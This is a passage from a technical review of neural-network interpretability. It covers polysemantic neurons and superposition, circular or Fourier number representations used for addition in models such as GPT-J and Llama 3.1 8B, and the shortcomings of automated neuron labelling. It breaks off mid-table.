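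Some notational features should be able to share a neuron more easily than others. A plus sign, like a two-word phrase, is either present or absent, and a token that is a plus sign can't also be the end of "social security". "Inside an equation" would be harder to combine with "subscript" or "plus sign", because it often occurs with both, than with a feature of legal or literary text, where equations are rare. The approximate size of a result has many possible values, so interference would be more harmful. The studies of notation discussed so far didn't test these predictions from the theory.

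### Polysemanticity, superposition and distributed representation

Polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition are different things, though researchers often use the terms loosely. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A feature has a distributed representation if the model represents it with a combination of neurons. A layer exhibits superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues point out that examining one neuron or one feature is therefore never enough to demonstrate superposition, which requires showing that the features outnumber the neurons.

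| Example | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition | Distributed representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons each respond to one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, and no feature uses a second neuron | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two features use two neurons, but each feature activates both | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Living female footballer" is the combination of a neuron for living people, one for women and one for football | No | No | Yes |
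| Two features share one neuron while others are free | Yes | No | No |

The first and third examples come from Gurnee and colleagues. In the first, information from elsewhere about whether the text is code or a novel lets the model distinguish between a neuron's two features.

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some neurons that respond to more than one feature, so superposition in a layer of neurons always produces polysemantic neurons. Superposition can occur without them only in places such as the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons.

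### Why polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition

The second row of the table describes a rotated basis. Suppose a fraction produces the activations (0.8, 0.6) in two neurons and a plus sign produces (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both features, so both look polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, so a later layer can read each feature perfectly. The dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is 1 for the fraction and 0 for the plus sign. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap, not by how neurons behave.

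Features in an MLP layer are unlikely to be arbitrarily rotated relative to the neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons in Pythia-1B with random combinations of neurons as detectors of the 21 phrases. The best 50 neurons did better than the best 50 combinations, so the features are at least partly aligned with neurons. Their argument that there are more features than neurons is reasonable, but it rests mainly on plausibility, and nobody has counted the features. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons and has probably learned about more people than that.

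A neuron can also become polysemantic by chance. The random weights at the start of training may connect two unrelated features to the same neuron, and training may then strengthen both connections. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that this can happen even in a network with more neurons than features. If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. On average, about five pairs will share one, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused.

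Partly because of this result, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact. It also defines polysemanticity more strictly than most. To count as polysemantic, a neuron must respond to two concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour on both. The neurons for "prime factors" and "social security" meet the first condition, but Gurnee and colleagues report no ablations of them, so the second is untested.

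Probes can mislead in a related way. If a probe needs two neurons to detect fractions, the cause could be superposition, or one neuron might respond to numerators and the other to denominators. Gurnee and colleagues faced this problem with athletes, because the model had a separate neuron for each sport. Recording which neurons fire together helps distinguish the two cases, since neurons that jointly detect fractions would fire on the same tokens, while numerator and denominator neurons would mostly fire on different ones.

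### When a neuron follows the word and not its meanings

A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers may be responding to the word itself rather than to two unrelated concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (April 2026), Ait Hou and Hwa tried to measure how often this happens. They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design, varying whether the word was the same and whether the meaning was the same.

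The last column of the table applies the design to the character "-". It is only an illustration, since Ait Hou and Hwa did not study symbols.

| Word | Meaning | Pair for "bank" | Illustration for "-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Two sentences about a lender | "9 - 4" and "226 - 68" |
| Same | Different | A lender and a riverside | "9 - 4" and "well-known" |
| Different | Same | "Bank" and a synonym | "9 - 4" and "9 minus 4" |
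| Different | Different | "Bank" and an unrelated word | "9 - 4" and "9 or 4" |

For each pair, they measured the cosine similarity between the MLP activations at the word in question. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations have the same pattern and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the averages were 0.117 and 0.076 respectively.

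They summarise the difference in a ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Suppose the word adds w to the similarity, the meaning adds m, and their combined effect is w + m. Ait Hou and Hwa's checks roughly support this assumption that the effects add up. R is then (w − m) / (w + m), and the word's share of the total is (1 + R) / 2. By this calculation, the word accounts for about 87% of the extra similarity in GPT-2's first layer and about 65% in its last.

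R falls with depth, as one would expect if the model starts from the token and gradually computes its meaning. R is already 0.71 for GPT-2's token embeddings, before any layer has processed the text. Ait Hou and Hwa take the higher value in the first MLP layer as evidence that the layer does more than pass on which token it received. For GPT-2, this evidence is weak because the increase is small and R is well below 0.71 in later layers.

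Ait Hou and Hwa also examined individual GPT-2 neurons that fire reliably on a particular word, which they selected without using the labels for meaning. Of these, 67.3% hardly distinguished between the word's two meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished strongly. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated a neuron flagged as polysemantic shared a word, though Ait Hou and Hwa stress that this figure applies only to such inputs. When they corrected the usual polysemanticity score for shared words, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer lost the label, and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this estimate conservative, but most of the flagged neurons still count as polysemantic after the correction.

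They don't deny that real superposition exists, and their objection hardly affects the compound-word result, because "Prime factors", "International Coven" and "Schönhe" have no word in common.

Many mathematical symbols have several uses, which makes it harder to tell whether a neuron that responds to one is polysemantic. A "-" can be the minus sign in "9 - 4", the negative sign in "-4", the hyphen in "well-known" or the dash in "pages 9-12". A neuron that fires on all four would look polysemantic to someone who classifies its activations by meaning, though "fires on the character" describes it completely. A neuron that fires only on the first two is harder to classify, since subtraction and negative numbers are closely related. One that fires on "9 - 4" and "9 minus 4" but not on "well-known" would be a better candidate for a subtraction neuron. Tokenizers complicate the comparison because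 many of them treat a character as a different token when a space precedes it.

Ait Hou and Hwa found that GPT-2's predictions fitted the intended meaning of an ambiguous word 73% of the time. Ablating neurons that respond to one meaning reduced this by 8 percentage points, while ablating neurons that respond to the word whatever its meaning reduced it by less than one. If "-" works similarly, removing a neuron that fires on every dash should have little effect on the model's ability to tell subtraction from hyphenation.

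### Features that may get their own neuron

Superposition is most useful for rare features, so common and important ones may escape it. In the toy models, the most important features got their own dimensions when features were usually present. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as dividing up a limited capacity. Each feature gets a share between 0 and 1, and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the share of a feature with direction w_i:

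C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ (w_i · w_j)²

The sum runs over all the features, including i itself. For three features 120 degrees apart, the denominator is 1 + ¼ + ¼, so each gets two-thirds of a dimension, and together they use two. In the 2022 study's toy model, equal sharing was often not the best solution, and many features got either a full dimension or none, depending on how much they reduced the error.

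*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise suggests that frequent features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as a reason the Pythia models have context neurons for French and for programming languages. They are less sure that it applies to important features that are either present or absent, since even a common feature can share a neuron with a rare one with little interference if the two never occur together.

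For mathematical notation, the argument depends on how much LaTeX the training text contains. A feature such as "inside an equation" might have its own neuron in a Pythia model but share neurons with other features in a model trained on ordinary web pages.

The direct evidence is thin and mixed. The title neuron in Pythia (at least within arXiv papers) and the comma neuron in GPT-2 medium each seem to respond to one kind of thing, but a division neuron in Llama 3 8B fires for the answers 1, 2, 7 and 8, which have no obvious connection. These examples do not show that a neuron for fractions or plus signs responds only to them.

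## How one number is spread over many neurons

A simple label for a neuron can be wrong even without superposition, because a neuron may respond to just one quantity and still encode only part of it, with other neurons encoding the rest. Several studies since 2024 have found that language models represent numbers in roughly this way, as positions on a small set of circles.

### A number as positions on several circles

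On a circle with period T, the number n has the position

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

so counting up by T goes once round the circle. A circle with period 10 works like a dial with ten marks, on which 7, 17 and 27 share a mark. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from an AI interpretability company, gives the example of 17. It sits at mark 1 on the circle with period 2, at 2 on the circle with period 5, at 7 on the circle with period 10 and at 17 on the circle with period 100. The circles lie along directions in the residual stream, and many neurons can write to the same direction.

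Adding two numbers means adding their angles separately on each circle. For 6 + 8, the circle with period 5 has 6 at mark 1 and 8 at mark 3, which add to 4. On the circle with period 10, 6 + 8 = 14, which lands on mark 4.

To see why a model might use several circles, suppose it scores each possible answer by how closely that answer's positions on the circles match the stored positions. On a circle with period T, a candidate that differs from the right answer by d scores cos(2πd/T). The table gives the scores if all four circles count equally.

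| Distance from right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The numbers 17 and 18 are very close together on the largest circle but easy to separate on the small ones. Since 17 and 27 are at the same point on every small circle, a model that worked like this would most often be wrong by 10. It would also confuse numbers exactly 100 apart, which are at the same point on all four circles.

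### Waves in GPT-2-XL

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of held-out sums right. They applied the logit lens to the output of each layer. On "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while most MLP layers raised the scores of numbers close to 108.

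A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves with different periods. When the researchers applied it to these scores, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether the model needs the waves, they removed either the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) or the longer ones from the layers' outputs and measured accuracy.

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
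|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

With the long waves removed from its MLP layers, the model still got the last digit right, but its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers caused errors of less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and the attention layers mainly determine its last digit. But removing the short waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLP layers must carry some of the last-digit information too. These results are about whole layers of a fine-tuned model, so they don't show what any one neuron does.

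The waves seem to come from ordinary language training. GPT-2 small got 54% of sums right when the researchers trained it on addition from random weights. When they gave it the pre-trained model's token embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in each of five runs. They also tested two models without fine-tuning, giving them four worked examples in the prompt. Multiples of 10 made up 93% of the errors in GPT-J and 73% in Microsoft's Phi-2.

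*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that waves in the embeddings are necessary but not sufficient for a probe to recover a number's remainder. Models with nearly the same wave pattern can differ greatly in how well a probe recovers it.

### A helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of these sums, a far higher share than it solved of the larger sums that Nikankin and colleagues used. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each number by its positions on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and its place along a straight line. They call the combined shape a helix, and it takes nine coordinates, two for each circle and one for the line.

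To test the helix description in GPT-J, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the state at that number's token with the helix's approximation of the state for the right number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. The true state raised it by 8.34 in the best layer, the helix by 7.21, and the helix's circles without its line by 6.83. A standard nine-dimensional summary (principal component analysis) raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

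Nine coordinates hold most of the information GPT-J uses about an operand when it adds, but less of what it uses in other tasks. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the standard summary.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotating these circles, a method they call the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two operands to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

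About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough to answer 80% of the prompts correctly when the rest were held at their average activations. The input to each neuron's nonlinearity rose and fell in waves as the operands changed. The researchers fitted a formula to each neuron's input, made of straight lines and waves with the four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with the formula's values, the neurons did about 75% as well as before. That's a good result for such a restricted formula, though it leaves a fair amount unexplained.

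They could not find out how the layers from 14 to 18 combine the operands. Their guess is that the model uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they did not manage to isolate this calculation. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suspect that the gated neurons in Llama allow other methods, and they note that the Llama neurons Nikankin and colleagues plotted look unlike the ones they found in GPT-J.

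GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with a circular representation of numbers. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common on sums that need a carry, which suggests that failing to carry doesn't explain them.

Other work finds similar circles. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) trained probes to read each digit as a position on a circle in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In Mistral's best layer, the probes recovered every number in the validation set. The Llama probes also worked on number words up to "fifty", which were not in their training data, with a peak accuracy of 68.6%. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Štefánik and colleagues found wave-like number codes across several model families and could predict arithmetic accuracy from how cleanly the output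 followed them.

### An addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, the 2026 paper behind Goodfire's post, goes furthest in connecting the circles to particular neurons. It examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" The researchers found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for a plain sum, rather than using a circle with twelve marks, as one might expect. It then converts 14 to February in later layers.

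They first looked for the layer that does the adding. They trained a search for directions in the residual stream that let them swap one piece of information, such as the starting month, between two prompts and change the answer as expected. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the month and the number of months separately. Just after it, they could reliably swap only the result, so this MLP does much of the combining.

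The 28 neurons described earlier are those in layer 18 whose value vectors have more than 40% of their length in the 16-dimensional space that holds the result of a plain sum. A random vector would have about 6%. The same search found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these are among the 28.

The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls regularly as the sum increases. The researchers could sort the neurons into separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. On "four hours after 18:00", the value vectors of the six neurons with period 5, scaled by their activations, add up to an arrow that points to mark 2, the position of 22 on that circle, though none of the six gives the answer alone.

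Gating may explain part of how this works. For the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor of the activation depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. Neuron 8887, for instance, has a gate that opens when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second factor responds to additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The identity above needs products of two inputs, which a gated neuron can supply. The researchers suggest only that multiplication helps to combine the inputs, and on plain sums they found no neuron that splits the inputs between its factors in this way.

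The next table shows the model's accuracy after different changes to layer 18. For the calendar and clock questions, it covers additions of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
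| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

Removing 28 neurons does much more harm than removing the other 14,000 or so in the layer, which is strong evidence that these 28 matter for all four tasks. Accuracy stays well above chance without the 28, so other layers or neurons must also contribute.

Patching shows more directly that the model computes an ordinary sum. The researchers moved the result from a months prompt into an unrelated addition prompt, again at layer 18. After "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14. Counting three or fifteen months from the same starting month leads to the same month, but the patched prompts gave different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month. Even when the model got the months question wrong, as with "twenty months after October", patching produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Patching also raised the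 probability of 114 along with 14, as one would expect from circles whose periods all divide 100.

Weekdays fit less neatly, because the results make sense only if the model counts Monday as 5 in some experiments and Saturday as 0 in others. The researchers acknowledge that this is messy and that they don't know how the model numbers the days.

### Steering at ten times the natural size

To test the circles themselves, the researchers used probes trained only on addition prompts. They measured the model's position on each circle, moved it to the position for a different sum, and ran the rest of the model. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the answers followed the chosen sum in all four tasks.

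However, they also moved each position to ten times its usual distance from the centre. Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote to its post that the circles were "many times the naturally occurring value" and that its account is therefore incomplete. According to the paper, such strong steering may be needed because the circles in layer 18 don't fully override what later layers do. Steering worked for most targets on the prompt "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

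This shows that later layers can use the circles, but an exaggerated signal might steer the model even if a normal one had little effect. The ablations and patches avoid this problem because they don't enlarge the signal. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, an unreviewed post on a personal website, reports reproducing the steering with separate code. The model gave the intended answer 60% of the time on addition (against 4% by chance), 55% on weekdays and 65% on months.

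### A neuron that seems to detect sums ending in 6

Suppose that a neuron's activation depends on the last digit r of the sum and equals cos(36°(r − 6)).

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 |

The neuron's role is to supply one coordinate of the circle with period 10, and that coordinate is highest when the sum ends in 6. About one sum in ten ends in 6, so in any large sample, the examples that activate the neuron most strongly all do. "Fires on sums that end in 6" would describe those examples perfectly, but not the neuron's role.

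The first neuron alone doesn't identify the last digit, because its activation is 0.81 for both 5 and 7. A second neuron, with activation sin(36°(r − 6)), gives −0.59 for 5 and 0.59 for 7, so the two neurons together distinguish these digits. The second neuron activates most strongly on numbers ending in 8 or 9, at 0.95 for each. Someone who labelled both neurons from their top examples would get two strange rules about last digits, with no indication that the neurons jointly encode the digit.

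The matching procedure Nikankin and colleagues used could give the first neuron a different label. It multiplies the neuron's activation by the logit the neuron gives to the correct answer. If the value vector follows the same curve as the activation, that product is as high for sums ending in 1 (−1 times −1) as for sums ending in 6. "Ends in 6" would then match only about half of the top prompts and fail the threshold, while "leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5" would match all of them.

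Negative activations matter in the real module too. Two of the 28 neurons have period 2. Neuron 10297 fires when one number is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd, while neuron 1712 responds when both numbers are even. Their value vectors point in almost the same direction, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so they push the answer opposite ways. A search for large positive activations would miss neuron 1712. When the researchers set only these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the correct month to the neighbouring months.

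### Rules of thumb or coordinates

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a field divided between researchers who think models add with an algorithm and those who think they match patterns. The circular code is the leading version of the first view and the "bag of heuristics" is the leading version of the second, but they often describe the same neurons.

| | Bag of heuristics | Circular code |
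|---|---|---|
| A neuron that peaks on sums ending in 6 | Applies a rule that favours such answers | Supplies part of a position on a circle |
| Its activation on other sums | Outside the rule | Also says where the sum lies |
| Other neurons with the same period | Further rules that add their own votes | Needed to complete the position |
| Patterns to expect | Any that help with the answer | Mostly waves with a few periods, such as 2, 5, 10 and 100 |

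Both accounts can be true of one neuron. A circle with period 2 has only two positions, so "the result is odd" and "the coordinate is −1" mean the same thing. In both accounts, the model reaches its answer by adding up many small contributions to the logits. The digit-by-digit account in *Modular Arithmetic* is a similar compromise.

The accounts may also describe different layers. Layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B builds the sum, while the heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B are in layers 16 to 31, and many of them could be converting a finished sum into a token. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons in GPT-J with the most direct effect on the answer, mostly in the later layers, also promote numbers in a periodic pattern.

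The conflict is over neurons whose patterns don't repeat every ten numbers. Neuron 3168 of layer 30 in Llama 3 8B has the labels "the result is 5" and "the result is between 4 and 6", and the tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05". A neuron that contributed only to the circle with period 10 would promote 15 and 25 as strongly as 5. Similarly, a wave with period 100 doesn't explain the neuron for results from 150 to 180, because it would peak again between 50 and 80. The multiplication neuron for multiples of 13 doesn't fit the usual periods either, though most of the evidence for circles concerns addition.

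A Fourier transform can describe any list of values, so enough waves can reproduce any of these patterns. The circular code is therefore informative only if a few periods are enough. Labels have the same weakness when there are many possible rules to choose from.

One fair test would be to replace the activations of the important addition neurons in Llama 3 8B with the values each account predicts, then compare accuracy on sums not used in the fitting. In the first run, each neuron would have one fixed activation when its label applies and another when it doesn't. In the second, its activation would be the best combination of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, with the same number of fitted values as in the first. The GPT-J experiment was similar to the second run, but it didn't test the labels for comparison.

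The accounts of a single neuron differ most in their predictions for sums far from its peak. A researcher could test them by setting the cosine neuron to zero and measuring how much the right answer's logit falls. If the neuron applies a rule about 6, the logit should fall only for sums ending in 6. If it supplies a coordinate, the drop should be proportional to the square of its activation. Sums ending in 1 would then show as large a drop as those ending in 6. The drop would be about 65% as large for sums ending in 5 or 7, and about 10% as large for those ending in 4 or 8.

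## How descriptions of neurons are made and why they are often wrong

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the inputs that activate them most strongly, so a neuron that supplies one coordinate of a circle could get the label "sums that end in 6". This method takes little effort and doesn't require guessing in advance what a neuron responds to. But it goes wrong in fairly predictable ways, and several groups have measured how often.

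### From a corpus to a label

A researcher runs a large collection of text through the model and records every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, the researcher keeps the few excerpts with the highest activations. A person or another language model then reads those excerpts and writes a short label for what they have in common.

A neuron's label can reflect only its responses to text in the corpus, and keeping only the strongest activations discards nearly all of those responses. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each and showed GPT-4 the five strongest for each neuron, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens would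 fire about 38,000 times in that much text, but its label would depend on at most 320 tokens.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the research organisation Transluce. They sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations, below the top range, which their labels might not describe.

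Ranking by highest activation also misses negative values, so Choi and colleagues collected the most positive and the most negative excerpts separately. One neuron's activations are most positive on texts about places such as the eastern Sierra and the US east coast, and most negative on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and the rest of the Pacific Northwest. Someone who saw only the positive excerpts might have called it a neuron for the word "east".

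### One neuron, three corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a neuron's label can depend on the choice of corpus. BERT is an older Google model that represents text as vectors instead of continuing it. The study's "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the final layer's vector for a token that stands for the whole sentence, not hidden units.

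The researchers took about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list suggests a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated.

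To find out how general this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of all 768 coordinates. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a coordinate has a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest in any direction are often close together and alike. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the top sentences in each corpus form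 a different group.

This explanation may apply less well to hidden units, which the study didn't test, because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis. The study also found some real patterns. For 1.9% of the pairs of coordinates and words, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less common along the coordinate in all four corpora. But working from a single corpus poses the same basic problem for any kind of neuron.

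### Why a corpus of papers produces mathematics labels

Suppose that 60% of the excerpts in a corpus of arXiv papers contain a formula. For a neuron that doesn't respond to mathematics at all, at least three of the five excerpts that activate it most strongly will still contain a formula about 68% of the time, and all five will about 8% of the time. If only 2% of the excerpts contain a formula, as might be true of ordinary web pages, all five will contain one for only about one such neuron in 300 million. How strongly five excerpts with formulas suggest that a neuron responds to mathematics therefore depends on how common formulas are in the corpus.

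A neuron that consistently responds to something else can also look mathematical. If it fires on standalone letters, its top excerpts in a corpus of papers will be full of variables such as x and n, and "mathematical variables" will seem the obvious label. In a corpus of novels, the same neuron would fire on people's initials.

Equations can also reach the top of the list because they are unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the 1% of Quora sentences least like the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons had mathematical equations at the top, although Quora is not a mathematical corpus. Removing the unusual sentences didn't eliminate the illusion, so they can't be its only cause.

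An easy precaution is to show the labeller random excerpts from the same corpus alongside those that activate the neuron most strongly. If both sets are full of formulas, mathematics doesn't explain why the neuron responds so strongly to the second set. Repeating the search in a corpus with little mathematics is even better, because a neuron for single letters should then respond to them in other contexts.

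### GPT-4 as the labeller

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to label by hand. Bills and colleagues automated both the labelling and the checking. GPT-4 read the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, with the activation next to each token, and wrote a label. To check the label, GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, using only the label to predict the activation at each token of some new excerpts on a scale from 0 to 10.

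The score is the correlation between the real activations a_t and the simulated ones s_t:

ρ = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (s_t − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages over all the tokens in the test. A score of 1 means that the simulated values rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

In notes for a university class, Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a second score that measures the effect on the model. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's predictions for the next token move, which gives a divergence D(simulated). Doing the same with the neuron's average activation gives D(average). The score is

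1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

so it is 1 if the label preserves everything the neuron contributes and 0 if the label is no better than the average. Because this takes a lot of computation, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which tracked the second score reasonably well.

Most scores were low. Choi and colleagues quote an average of 0.151, and Atkinson and Feucht give 0.147 for layer 10. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the "vast majority" of labels scored poorly. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models.

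The format of the prompt doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Lee and colleagues tried simpler formats, such as plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. For randomly chosen neurons, this raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels. With GPT-4 as the labeller, the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, which is no real difference. (They used a weaker simulator than Bills and colleagues did, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

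OpenAI acknowledged that many neurons may be too complicated for a short label, and that even a high-scoring label describes only a correlation with the input. In its example, a neuron that fires on full stops would get the same label whether it was making a capital letter more likely or counting sentences.

### Checking the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels drawn at random from the about 1,700 in this distribution that had scored at least 0.8. They looked for two kinds of error: inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, and inputs that activate the neuron but don't fit the label.

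For the first kind, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. The neuron fired on 64% of them. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label, which it did 50% of the time. The average F1 score was 0.56. (Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall. This reverses the usage for probes, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron.)

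A neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. One labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. The test counted any activation above zero as firing, so some of the mismatches on the second test may be very weak activations that make little difference to the model.

Huang and colleagues explain how a label this poor can score so well. Bills and colleagues calculated each score on ten excerpts, five of them with top activations and five random. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts, and if a share n of the corpus contains it, the probability of that is

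1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the label gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time, although half of it is wrong.

The wording of the labels is also a problem. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", and many name a general category followed by "specifically" and a narrower one. It is unclear whether a label such as "mathematical symbols, specifically plus signs" predicts that the neuron fires on a minus sign, so the label is hard to prove wrong.

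The researchers also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. They grouped neurons whose labels concerned numbers, verbs, places or expressions of time, and chose tasks that depend on each concept. The number tasks included converting miles to kilometres and comparing two years. They then replaced the neurons' activations with those from a different prompt and checked whether the output changed to match that prompt.

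For most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers were a partial exception, doing better than chance. It worked much better on every task to rank neurons by how strongly they fired on the relevant tokens in the test prompts and how weakly they fired on the others. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's output as predicted.

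### Which scores can detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat every test of a label as a comparison between two lists, one of the neuron's activation on each input and one of whether each input fits the label. They tried 18 ways of comparing the lists and checked whether each could detect an obvious mistake.

Their first check randomly removes half of the inputs that fit a correct label, which makes the label too narrow. The second adds as many wrong inputs as there were right ones, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. In another experiment, they measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose correct label they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. The table shows four of the 18 scores. The last column is 1 for a perfect ranking and close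 to 0 for a random one.

| Score | Falls when label is too narrow | Falls when label is too broad | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
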